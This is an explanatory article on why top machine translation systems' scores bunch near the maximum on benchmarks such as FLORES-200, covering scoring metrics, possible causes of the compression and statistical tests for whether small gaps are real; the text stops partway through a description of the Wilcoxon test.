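# Score compression at the top of machine translation benchmarks

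## What does a translation benchmark measure, and what is score compression?

A machine translation benchmark is a set of texts and a method for scoring translations of them, used to compare translation systems. Score compression occurs when strong systems' scores bunch in a narrow band near the top of the scale. The order of the systems then depends on small differences, so a new test set, another scoring method or a fresh sample of sentences can change it. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade 22 systems from 0 to 100 on a widely used Chinese-to-English test, and all 22 scored between 87.26 and 95.13.

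### From source text to leaderboard

A benchmark starts with source segments, the units that a system has to translate. A segment may be a sentence or a whole paragraph. Most benchmarks also supply a reference for each segment, which is a translation by a human professional. Every system under test translates all the segments, and a scoring method gives each output a number. The usual system-level score is the plain average of these numbers over the N segments of the test set:

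S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Sort the systems by S and the result is a leaderboard.

S estimates how well a system translates text like that in the test set, in one language direction, by one scorer's standards. This is narrower than overall translation quality. The average also hides how errors are distributed. A system that translates 99 segments perfectly and scores zero on the hundredth has the same average, 99 out of 100, as one that scores 99 on every segment, but a hospital translating discharge notes would not consider them equally good.

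FLORES-200 is the best-known fixed test set. Li and colleagues count 1,012 short sentences in each of 204 languages in its public test portion. It extends an earlier set from Facebook AI Research, which Goyal, Gao and colleagues describe in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. They took a third of the English sentences from Wikinews, a third from Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and a third from the travel guide Wikivoyage, usually three to five consecutive sentences per article. Professional translators, who were not allowed to use machine translation, translated them into 101 languages. Reviewers at a second company then checked a fifth of the sentences and sent back the translations for any language that scored below 90 out of 100. Even in the languages that passed, an average of 15% of the reviewed sample had major or critical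 errors.

Because every sentence exists in every language, any language can serve as the source for any other, which gave the 101-language version 10,100 translation directions. But only the English text is original, so in a Chinese-to-English test, the Chinese source is itself a translation of the English reference. Goyal and colleagues expected this to have a marginal effect for languages with little training data, because systems still made many severe mistakes in them. That reasoning hardly applies to strong systems on a major language pair.

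The Conference on Machine Translation, still called WMT from its years as a workshop, has run translation contests since 2006. For its main contest, the General Machine Translation task, the organisers instead collect new texts every year, commission reference translations and give teams a short window (two weeks in 2026) to return their translations. They then publish the texts, the outputs and the human judgements, so others can use that year's test set as a benchmark.

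*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had 60 systems, of which 36 came from participants and 24 were language models and online services that the organisers added for comparison. The English material included opinion pieces from February 2025, threads from the social network Mastodon, YouTube clips and a piece of amateur fiction. The organisers looked for recent material because systems may already have been trained on older texts. They used only texts originally written in the source language, aimed for about 9,000 words per domain, and cut the documents into segments of roughly 100 words.

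Human judges determine the official WMT ranking. In 2025, the organisers still used automatic metrics to select about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, and they released an early automatic ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that generate many candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. For the 2026 contest, with 23 language directions, WMT (2026) announced that there would be no early ranking and that people would judge every submission except obviously broken ones. Many language pairs were to have no human reference translation. The findings papers list the range of ranks each system could hold next to its score, because a small difference between scores may be due to chance.

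### How the scoring methods work

The oldest automatic methods count overlap with the reference. BLEU takes sequences of one, two, three and four words and computes, for each length n, the share pₙ of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference, so a system gains nothing by leaving out the difficult parts. A second overlap metric, chrF, uses sequences of up to six characters, so the right word with the wrong ending gets partial credit. Its usual form is 5PR / (4P + R), where P is the share of the output's sequences found in the reference and R is the share of the reference's sequences found in the output. The formula gives more weight to R. A variant, chrF++, adds single words and word pairs. BLEU and chrF normally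 pool their counts over the whole test set instead of averaging segment scores.

Overlap is easy to compute and works in any language with a reference translation, but it doesn't give credit for paraphrases. If the reference reads "The doctor postponed the appointment" and a system writes "The physician put off the visit", the only word they share is "the".

Learned metrics are meant to overcome this. COMET is a neural network trained on large collections of past human judgements. It converts the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and predicts the score a human judge would give. xCOMET, a successor, also marks the stretches of text it classifies as errors. Google's MetricX is a language model also trained to predict human scores, but its higher scores mean worse translations.

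Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, takes only the source and the translation as input, and recent versions of xCOMET and MetricX can also run this way. The method therefore works where no reference exists, and a poor reference cannot distort its scores. One weakness is that CometKiwi has no input specifying which language the translation should be in.

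An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score translations. The best-known prompts come from *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023). With one of them, GEMBA-DA, the model scores each segment separately from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"), and the system-level score is the average. The prompt names the two languages and includes the source, the translation and, optionally, a reference. "DA" stands for direct assessment, an older practice of asking people for a single number. The scale is continuous in principle, but GPT-4's answers were nearly all multiples of five.

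Human evaluation at WMT now mostly uses Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Error Span Annotation* as a cheaper way to get expert-level results. An annotator first marks every error in the translation as minor or major, then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100 with those marks in view. In one of their examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German using a verb for entering data into a machine. The annotator marked the verb and gave the segment 70. For 2026, the organisers planned a contrastive version of ESA, in which the annotator sees several systems' translations side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested a version in which scores move in steps of five and each band has a description. A score from 85 to 100 means the translation is "very good" and needs little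 or no proofreading.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks more of the annotator, who must be a trained professional. For each error the annotator picks a severity and also a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. Nobody assigns an overall score. A formula computes it from the marks, in its simplest form:

MQM = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

In MQM, a segment with two major errors scores −10. A segment twice as long with the same error rate scores −20, so MQM scores depend on segment length, while ESA scores don't have to.

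| Method | What the scorer sees besides the translation | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | Reference | 100 | 0 |
| COMET (2022 version) | Source and reference | 1 | 0 |
| xCOMET | Source, usually reference | 1 | 0 |
| MetricX | Source, reference or both | 0 | 25 |
| CometKiwi | Source | 1 | 0 |
| GEMBA-DA | Source, optionally reference | 100 | 0 |
| ESA | Source | 100 | 0 |
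| MQM | Source | 0 | No limit |

Almost all of these scales have a natural maximum. The exception is the first generation of COMET, from 2020, which was trained on standardised human scores and has no fixed maximum. MQM has a maximum of zero, which means the annotator found no errors, and no minimum, so its scores in WMT's tables are negative.

Metrics differ in how close a good translation can come to the maximum score. A system must reproduce the reference word for word to score 100 on BLEU, so an excellent translation normally scores far below that. On GEMBA-DA or ESA, a translation without errors should score at or near 100, so an even better one can score little or no higher.

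### An easy test and a hard one

Suppose that five systems take two tests, and the same judge scores both from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

| System | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.8 | 82 |
| B | 94.6 | 84 |
| C | 94.5 | 83 |
| D | 94.2 | 71 |
| E | 93.9 | 60 |
| Range (best minus worst) | 0.9 | 24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 9.3 |

The left-hand column shows score compression because all five systems score within a point of each other, close to the top. The range and the standard deviation both measure the spread, and both depend on which systems are in the table. Without systems D and E, the range on the hard test shrinks from 24 points to 2.

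Compression can come from a ceiling effect, the loss of information when a test is so easy that most systems score near its maximum. Suppose nine in ten segments of the easy test are so simple that all five systems earn the same high mark on them. If A beats E by 9 points on the remaining tenth, their averages differ by only 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points, so a real difference in ability barely shows. A test so hard that all five systems score between 2 and 4 has a floor effect and is no more useful than the easy one. Scores can also be close together because the systems really are about equally good, or because the scorer gives nearly everything the same mark.

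Discrimination is how well a test separates systems of different quality, relative to its noise. The comparison with noise matters because gaps between scores can grow without adding information. Printing xCOMET scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, for example, multiplies every gap by a hundred. Suppose that drawing another sample of similar sentences typically shifts the gap between two systems by half a point on the easy test and by a point and a half on the hard one. A's lead of 0.2 over B on the easy test is then well within the noise. On the hard test, the gap of 22 points between A and E is about fifteen times the noise, so the test separates those two very well, but B's lead of 2 over A is barely larger than the noise. A harder test can therefore separate systems well across the whole range without reliably ranking the top ones.

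The two columns also show a rank reordering, a change in the order of the same systems from one test to another. A falls from first to third, while D and E keep their places. A may have come first on the easy test by luck, or the hard test may contain a different kind of text, such as contracts, that B and C translate better. The table alone is not enough to tell which.

### Who relies on the order

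Buyers use rankings to choose a translation supplier, and prices differ far more than scores tend to. Kocmi and colleagues estimated the cost of translating the main WMT25 test set with each language model at the prices of the time. The estimates were $250.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on, $31.70 for GPT-4.1 and $6.60 for DeepSeek-V3. Someone who pays 38 times as much for the top-ranked model needs to know that its lead is real and that it holds for their own kind of text.

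Model developers often care most about how versions of their own system rank against each other. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, the University of Amsterdam team (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of picking the best of several candidate translations on the WMT25 test set, and used the better one in its 2026 entry. Developers make many such choices, and most of the possible gains are small. If small gains don't show up in the benchmark scores, a team may throw away a useful change or keep a harmful one. Li and colleagues add that compressed scores are also a weak signal for the later stages of a model's training.

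A benchmark's ranking affects what researchers build the following year. WMT aims, among other things, to provide a basis of comparison for future work. On its 2026 task page, it recommended that newcomers start from the previous year's open systems, and it singled out the top one, Tencent's Hunyuan, with a tutorial on how to adapt it. If the ranking is wrong, other groups can spend a year building on a system that should not have come first.

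## How close are the best systems' scores, and why do they bunch?

HardMTBench, which Li and colleagues at Tencent published in May 2026, tests Chinese–English translation in specialist fields such as law and medicine. To show that the field needed a harder test, they measured how well FLORES-200 still separates current systems. They gave 22 systems the same instruction to return only the translation, then scored the output with GEMBA-DA, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and with xCOMET-XXL, the largest version of xCOMET.

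The 22 entries come from 14 models, eight of which ran twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. The models range from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open models such as Google's Gemma4-E2B. Two commercial translation services and three of Tencent's own translation models were also tested.

From Chinese to English, the GEMBA-DA scores ran from 87.26 to 95.13, a range of 7.87 points with a standard deviation of 2.29. From English to Chinese, they ran from 86.43 to 94.79, a range of 8.37 with a standard deviation of 2.04. The mean xCOMET score was 96.16% from Chinese to English and 94.44% from English to Chinese.

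The weaker models account for most of that range. Into English, 14 of the 22 entries lie between 93.25 and 95.13, and the next one down is almost two points lower. These are the ten best GEMBA-DA scores in each direction:

| Place | Chinese to English | Score | English to Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.13 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.79 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 94.87 | GPT-5.5 | 94.71 |
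| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.84 | Gemma4-31B | 94.69 |
| 4 | Gemma4-31B | 94.76 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.49 |
| 5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.57 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.38 |
| 6 | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 94.52 | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 94.30 |
| 7 | Qwen-MT-Plus | 94.35 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 94.14 |
| 8 | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 94.07 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no reasoning | 94.11 |
| 9 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, no reasoning | 94.06 | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 94.01 |
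| 10 | Gemma4-26B-A4B, no reasoning | 93.79 | Qwen-MT-Plus | 93.99 |

The first and tenth systems are 1.34 points apart in one direction and 0.80 in the other. Switching on Gemma4-31B's reasoning mode raised its score into English from 91.34 to 94.76, a gain more than twice the gap between first and tenth. The top ten into English by xCOMET are also close, within 0.95 points, but some of them are different systems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first by GEMBA-DA and eighth by xCOMET.

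### Other tests and other languages

Newer systems' scores bunch in the same way. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) scored 38 entries on FLORES-200 in November 2026, again with gpt-oss-120b as the GEMBA judge. For translation between English and 31 other widely supported languages, excluding Chinese, the ten best entries averaged from 91.54 to 93.21, with Claude Opus 5.5 first.

Researchers report near-saturation elsewhere too. In one part of a WMT25 side contest on terminology, systems translated single sentences from software documentation with a short glossary. Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, found that the top systems used the right term almost every time, though long financial documents were still difficult. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks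 Miss*, checked well-known multilingual benchmarks against a list of criteria and judged that neither FLORES-200 nor WMT24++, a 55-language extension of the 2024 contest set, was still difficult for leading models. Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their paper on the main WMT25 contest "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

Scores are lower and further apart in languages with less training data. *Hy-MT3* also covers 64 such languages paired with English, where the ten best systems score between 87.27 and 90.83, about twice the spread. For translation between Mandarin and five languages of China's minorities and regions (Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese), the best system, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 71.80 and the tenth best 67.87.

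It is hard to say how far those languages are from the ceiling, though. When the Hunyuan team scored the same Mandarin translations with TransRubric, its own method, in which two other language models list the errors before giving a score, GPT-6.1-Sol got 92.12. A difference of 20 points between two judges suggests that at least one of them evaluates translations into these languages poorly. The company Cohere had a similar problem while training a translation model. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that one training step, which used an LLM judge's scores as the reward, made the model worse in a few low-resource languages, and they blame the judge's weakness in those languages.

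Skorobogat and colleagues avoid that difficulty by having the judge compare English with English. A model translates an English text through a chain of four languages and back, and the judge looks for changes in meaning. A result passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100 on an MQM-style scale. On chains of widely used languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, the best of 22 entries, Gemini-3-Flash, passed 97.0% of the time. On two chains with languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, it passed 59.2% of the time, the runner-up passed 32.0%, and 16 of the 22 entries passed less than 10%, a floor effect.

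So compression at the top mainly affects well-resourced languages and ordinary text. It has at least six possible causes, several of which can operate at once, and they call for different remedies. For example, a harder test set does not fix a scorer that cannot tell which of two good translations is better.

### Easy segments dilute differences

Suppose that two systems tie on most segments and differ on a share p of them, by an average of d points. The gap between their system-level scores is then

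gap = p × d

If the first and tenth systems on FLORES-200 tie on 90% of the segments, for example, the 1.34-point difference in their overall scores comes from a 13.4-point gap on the other 10%.

Easy segments on which two systems tie shrink both the gap between their average scores and the random variation in that gap. If the systems tie exactly on 90% of a test, removing those segments multiplies both by ten. A test of 1,012 sentences with 90% ties therefore compares the two systems about as well as 101 sentences that do separate them. Dropping the easy segments can give a benchmark a much wider spread of scores without making it better at ranking the same two systems, unless new hard segments replace them.

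There is good evidence that easy text is common. After the first of five training steps, Cohere's model could translate more than 90% of its training documents without major errors. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere discarded most of these documents because a model learns little from texts it already translates well. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) collected human judgements from the 2022 and 2023 WMT contests. Between 19% and 63% of the translations had no errors, depending on the data set, and systems have improved since then.

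FLORES-200 may be especially easy from Chinese to English because its Chinese text is translated. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work showing that translated source text makes a translation task easier, and that it once led researchers to announce wrongly that machines had matched human translators. The scores of Li and colleagues give only mixed support for the idea that FLORES-200 is easier in this direction. The average xCOMET score is higher into English than into Chinese, but the average GEMBA-DA score is slightly lower (92.66 against 92.97), and scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable.

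If dilution is the cause, gaps should widen on the harder segments of a test when the systems and the scorer stay the same. On HardMTBench, the lead of the seven strongest entries over the seven weakest grew from 10 GEMBA-DA points on fairly easy segments to 23 on hard ones, and their lead over the middle group grew from 2.3 to 6.0. This supports dilution as an explanation for compression across the whole field, but it doesn't show whether the leaders also move apart from one another. The difficulty rating also has to come from something other than the systems' own scores, because picking the segments on which system B did worst would give system A a lead even if the two were equally good.

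### The judge uses only a few values

A GEMBA-DA judge that scores in multiples of five, as GPT-4 nearly always did, will probably give a translation with no obvious fault 90, 95 or 100. Two translations that it would score 96 and 94 on the full scale both get 95. The better system scores higher only on segments where a rounding threshold falls between the two translations' full-scale scores.

Averages can still differ finely when segments are scored in steps of five points. With 1,012 segments, one step on a single segment moves the system-level score by 0.005. But a small lead may come from very few segments. If gpt-oss-120b also scores in steps of five, GPT-5.5's lead of 0.03 over Gemini 3.1 Pro into English is equivalent to scoring one step higher on a net total of about six segments.

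Dilution also produces ties, so counting ties cannot separate the two causes. One way to test whether tied translations are equally good is to show the judge both side by side, several times and in both orders. If it keeps preferring the same system's version despite having scored the two equally, the scale failed to capture a difference. If its preferences split evenly, the translations are probably equally good, at least as far as this judge can tell.

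Side-by-side judging seems to help. *Nvidia-Nemo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission* (2025) reports that the open model Qwen3's scores correlated better when it scored all the candidate translations of a text together than when it scored each one separately. One possible reason is that the judge uses the scale more finely. Another is that it notices an error more easily when a rival translation avoids it.

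### Metrics struggle to tell good translations apart

COMET and related metrics were trained on output that contained many bad translations. A metric could do well by recognising these, which is a different task from ranking several good translations of the same sentence.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on English–German paragraphs from the 2023 contest. For each source text, they compared a metric's ordering of the systems' translations with the ordering by professional MQM annotators, using a rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). They then repeated the comparison using only source texts that every system had translated without a major error:

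| Metric | All source texts | Only good translations |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.267 | 0.136 |
| COMET | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4 lists the errors) | 0.462 | 0.368 |

Part of the fall is unavoidable because, without major errors, all human scores lie between −5 and 0 and many are equal, so even a very good metric has less variation to correlate with. But this applies equally to every row, and COMET lost more than half of its correlation while the error-listing judge lost only a fifth. This suggests that COMET misses differences that people can see.

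The systems in that study are now at least three years old. xCOMET also scored well below LLM judges in the WMT26 metrics contest, whose results *Hy-MT3* reproduces. One measure in the contest was how well a metric's score differences between translations matched the differences that people found. On this measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 as a judge, xCOMET-XXL 0.540, and plain chrF 0.601. These figures cover translations of every quality, so they cannot show whether xCOMET is weak mainly on good translations.

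A metric can also bunch scores far below its maximum. In Cohere's comparison of 14 entries, xCOMET scores on WMT24++ all lay between 76.6 and 81.8. The same entries' GEMBA scores on the WMT26 texts spanned 16.2 points, compared with 5.2 for xCOMET. This suggests that the choice of metric affects the bunching, but the texts also differed, which may explain some or all of the gap. A better test would use different scorers on the same translations. If experts can reliably distinguish systems that a metric scores about the same, the metric is causing the bunching. If the segments are simply easy, the experts would find no difference either.

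Li and colleagues scored the same FLORES-200 translations with two quite different methods, and both gave the top systems similar scores. One metric's failure to detect differences is therefore unlikely to fully explain these close scores, although the two methods could share a weakness.

### The reference translations contain errors

A reference-based metric may mark down a correct translation where the reference is wrong. All good systems lose points on such a segment, so it distinguishes them poorly. The metric can even favour a weaker system that makes the same mistake as the reference.

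Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, checked the Japanese, Asante Twi (spoken in Ghana), Jinghpaw (northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani translations in FLORES+, the maintained successor to FLORES-200. For each language, one native speaker with fluent English compared the first 50 English sentences of the development set with their translations, labelled the errors and rated how serious they were, with "critical" meaning that an error makes the translation unfit for use.

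| Language | Correct, of 50 | Critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% |

Some of the errors lose the original meaning. The English text reports a remark that a photogenic politician was "more style than substance", but the Japanese reference says he looks better in photographs than in real life. Other problems come from the English text. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing. The annotator also knew of none for spring, because the region where people speak the language doesn't have four seasons.

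The FLORES team did not publish the formula behind its 90% threshold, so Taguchi and colleagues devised their own. It gives a sentence full marks if it is correct, two thirds for a minor error, one third for a major error and nothing for a critical one. A second formula, which counts errors per word, is more lenient and puts Asante Twi at 94%, with the other three languages still below 90%. The comparison with the official threshold is therefore only approximate. Each language also had only one annotator, so we can't check how far another speaker would agree. These limitations are unlikely to change the conclusion for Jinghpaw, which had one correct sentence in 50.

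The same researchers then trained a translation model for Jinghpaw on folktales, dictionary examples and filtered web text. From English to Jinghpaw, its BLEU score rose from 4.15 to 12.78 on held-out narratives and from 16.95 to 23.01 on dialogues, but fell from 10.97 to 3.60 on FLORES+. Someone using only FLORES+ would conclude that the training had made the model much worse. The difference in subject matter between folktales and Wikinews may explain much of the drop, but bad reference translations would have the same effect.

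They also built fake translations from only filler words and the names in each English sentence, and these earned BLEU scores above zero in every language they tried. They worry about this more than they should, because the average was 0.29, while their real systems scored up to about 25.

The study's four languages do not include Chinese, so it does not measure the quality of the Chinese half of FLORES. In Chinese-to-English translation, the reference is the original English text, and mistakes by the FLORES translators can affect only the source. The top systems' scores bunch in that direction too, so mistranslated references cannot be the main cause there. For other directions, researchers could test whether mistranslated references are the cause by correcting them or commissioning new ones, then scoring the same outputs again. If the gaps between systems grow mainly on the segments with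 corrected references, the old references were narrowing those gaps.

### Test data and scorers leak into training

The FLORES texts and their translations have been public for years, and a model that has memorised the reference translations can score well without translating well. If most leading models were trained on this data, their scores will all rise towards the top.

In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, an older multilingual model whose documented training data include FLORES. Their control was Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reported training on FLORES. Bloomz reached BLEU scores between 40 and 90 on FLORES when translating into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, it scored close to zero from English into those three languages. It couldn't translate into them and was reproducing memorized FLORES reference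 translations.

The leak also spreads between translation directions. Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised them. Its BLEU scores rose by up to 16 points in most directions it had not trained on, such as from one of the ten languages into another. But its COMET scores fell in nearly all directions, perhaps because it translated the sentences it had not memorised less well. Leaving a language pair out of the training data therefore does not prevent contamination if the same target sentences appear in another pair.

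Two warning signs suggest that a model was trained on the test data. The first is an unusually high BLEU score for a given COMET score. A COMET score of 0.9 with a BLEU score of 40 is normal for a good system, but the same COMET score with a BLEU score of 80 means that the output repeats the reference almost word for word. The second is a large drop in BLEU when researchers replace the names in the source sentences but score against the old references. With all names replaced, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU points. Llama also lost about 10, because a correct translation of the altered sentence no longer matches the reference. Only the loss beyond that of a clean model counts as evidence, so this test is weaker than it first appears.

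Both models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the experiments show what memorisation looks like but don't measure how much today's leading systems have memorised. The most direct check is to test those systems on new sentences of the same kind and difficulty as FLORES, written after the models have finished training. Models that had memorised the old references would score lower on the new set, and the drops would differ if some had memorised more than others. If the old sentences were merely easy, the scores would stay high and close together.

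Scoring methods can also leak into training. Besides using an LLM judge as a training reward, Cohere had a second model edit draft translations until the judge found no major errors or ten rounds had passed. If developers all train against similar judges, those judges will probably find few faults in their systems, whether or not human readers would agree. Changing the test set doesn't remove this kind of leak, and only an unrelated scorer or human evaluators can reveal it. A large mismatch between two scorers is a reason to look more closely. For translation into Chinese, Tencent's Hy-MT2-30B-A3B ranks first of 22 by xCOMET but thirteenth by GEMBA-DA. Training towards a metric like xCOMET could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary differences in the qualities the two metrics reward.

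### The systems really have become equally good

The systems may also score close together because they translate about equally well. Their developers use much of the same public text and borrow one another's methods, and one correct translation of an ordinary travel-guide sentence can be only slightly better than another. On FLORES-200 into Chinese, Gemma4-31B, an open model with only 31 billion parameters, came within 0.10 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

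People also struggle to agree on which of two translations is better. *Hy-MT3* describes a trial in which ten professional annotators scored three candidate translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts, and experts then revised those scores to produce a standard ranking. On average, an annotator picked the better of two translations in 54.7% of pairs, not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve without ties. The rate could be this low because the translations were equally good or because the annotators were inconsistent. The annotators' scores for the same translation did vary widely, with an average standard deviation of 15.57 points.

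The round-trip experiment gives some evidence against full convergence. On the chains of widely used languages, each five translations long, the ten best entries passed between 81.0% and 97.0% of the time. If every translation had the same independent chance of spoiling a text, those rates would correspond to 95.9% and 99.4% for a single translation, and the 16-point gap would shrink to 3.5 points. The assumption is crude, because small errors can also add up along the chain. All but one of the entries were open models, so the result is weak evidence about the gap between, for example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

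Convergence is harder to establish than the other explanations because the evidence for it is a failure to find a difference. That failure is informative only if the evaluation was sensitive enough to detect one, which requires many segments, hard texts, and careful experts who see the translations side by side. An easier first step is to compare the outputs directly. If two systems produce nearly the same sentences, no scorer could separate them. If their sentences differ but earn the same scores, either the translations are equally good or the scorer is missing a difference in quality.

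Easy segments are the best-supported explanation for the close scores of the leading Chinese–English systems on FLORES-200. This partly overlaps with the explanation that the systems have converged on that kind of text, since a segment is easy for a group of systems when all of them translate it well. Difficult text can distinguish the two explanations. If the leaders remain level on it even when experts compare their translations, they have converged more generally, and a harder test will not restore a ranking.

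## When is a gap between two high scores real?

A gap between two systems is real if the leading system would still be ahead on fresh text of the same kind. A test set is a sample of that text. Another 1,012 sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage would have given every system a slightly different score, and some adjacent systems on the leaderboard would have swapped places. Researchers can estimate this sampling error from the scores themselves.

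### Sampling error in a paired comparison

Both systems translate the same segments, so the quantity to study is the difference on each segment, d = A's score − B's score. The average of these differences is the gap between the two system-level scores. Its standard error is the typical distance between the gap on this sample and the gap over all similar text:

standard error = s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of segments.

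Suppose s is 8 points, roughly the value for two systems that tie on 70% of the segments and differ by 15 points, in either direction, on the rest. With the 1,012 segments of FLORES-200, the standard error is then 8 / 31.8 = 0.25 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about half a point, on each side of the observed gap.

In Li and colleagues' Chinese-to-English results, each of the ten best entries leads the next one down by less than 0.3 points, and the average lead is 0.15. If s is 8, none of these leads is statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in first place, has a significant lead over the fifth entry but not over the second, third or fourth.

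If two neighbouring systems truly differ by 0.15 points and the standard error of the difference is 0.25, one test ranks them correctly with probability Φ(0.15 / 0.25) ≈ 0.72, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent tests of the same size agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60. Two benchmarks that rank neighbours differently may therefore still be measuring the same thing.

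Pairing matters because systems tend to find the same segments hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation between the standard error of the gap and those of the two separate scores:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B

The correlation r measures how closely the two systems' segment scores move together. At r = 0.5, with equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance of the difference between the scores. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) Error bars around each system's own score are therefore the wrong way to compare two systems, because they can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly significant.

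### How many segments does a small gap need?

The power of a test is its chance of finding a difference significant when the difference really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a true gap of δ points and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the required number of segments is

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) · s / δ)²

With s still at 8 points, this gives:

| True gap | Segments needed | Test sets the size of FLORES-200 |
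|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | about 22,300 | 22 |
| 0.5 points | about 2,010 | 2 |
| 1 point | about 500 | half of one |

The result depends heavily on s. If s were 4 instead of 8, a quarter of the segments would be enough. Anyone with the segment scores can compute s directly, and should do so before choosing a test size. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates the calculation for tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Its documentation cites Card and colleagues, who found standard language-processing test sets too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

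With 1,012 segments, a test has only about 9% power to detect a true gap of 0.15 points. To reach significance, the observed gap has to be at least 0.49 points, more than three times the true one, so the few significant results overstate the gap. A small but significant lead on a test of this size will therefore usually shrink when someone repeats the comparison on new text.

A non-significant gap also doesn't show that two systems are equally good. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.03 points when translating into English, with a standard error of 0.25 and a confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.52. That interval rules out a one-point lead for either system but not a 0.4-point lead. To claim that two systems tie, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the interval excludes anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition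 Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of equivalence test to check whether a model's behaviour has changed.

### Three tests, step by step

The standard error formula works for any average. BLEU pools its counts instead of averaging segment scores, so it needs another method. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed paired bootstrap resampling:

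1. Translate the N segments with both systems.
2. Draw N segments at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some segments will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute both systems' scores on this artificial test set and note which is higher.
4. Repeat the draw about 1,000 times.
5. If one system wins at least 95% of the draws, conclude that it is better.

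Koehn tested the method on European Parliament proceedings translated into English from Spanish and from Danish. On 30,000 sentences, the Spanish system led by 2.0 BLEU points. On 100 smaller tests of 300 sentences each, it scored higher 99 times, but the bootstrap reached 95% confidence in only 65 of them. The method therefore had low power on tests of this size, missing a real gap about a third of the time.

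The 95% rule is also more lenient than it appears. If two systems are equally good, each has about a 5% chance of winning at least 95% of the draws, so the rule produces a false winner about one time in ten. A stricter version sorts the 1,000 gaps, drops the top and bottom 2.5%, and checks whether zero lies in the interval that remains.

The permutation test, which translation researchers often call approximate randomization, assumes that the two systems are interchangeable and estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. For each segment, the program swaps the two systems' scores with probability one half. It then computes the gap between the averages, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one. For BLEU, the program swaps the translations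 themselves and recomputes the metric. The blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020) notes that SacreBLEU, a widely used scoring program, has offered both methods since version 2.0, and that they appear to lead to the same conclusions in machine translation.

WMT uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks:

1. Take the difference between the two systems on each segment and drop the ties.
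2. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring the sign, with 1 for the smallest. Equal differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the segments that A won, and separately those of the segments that B won.
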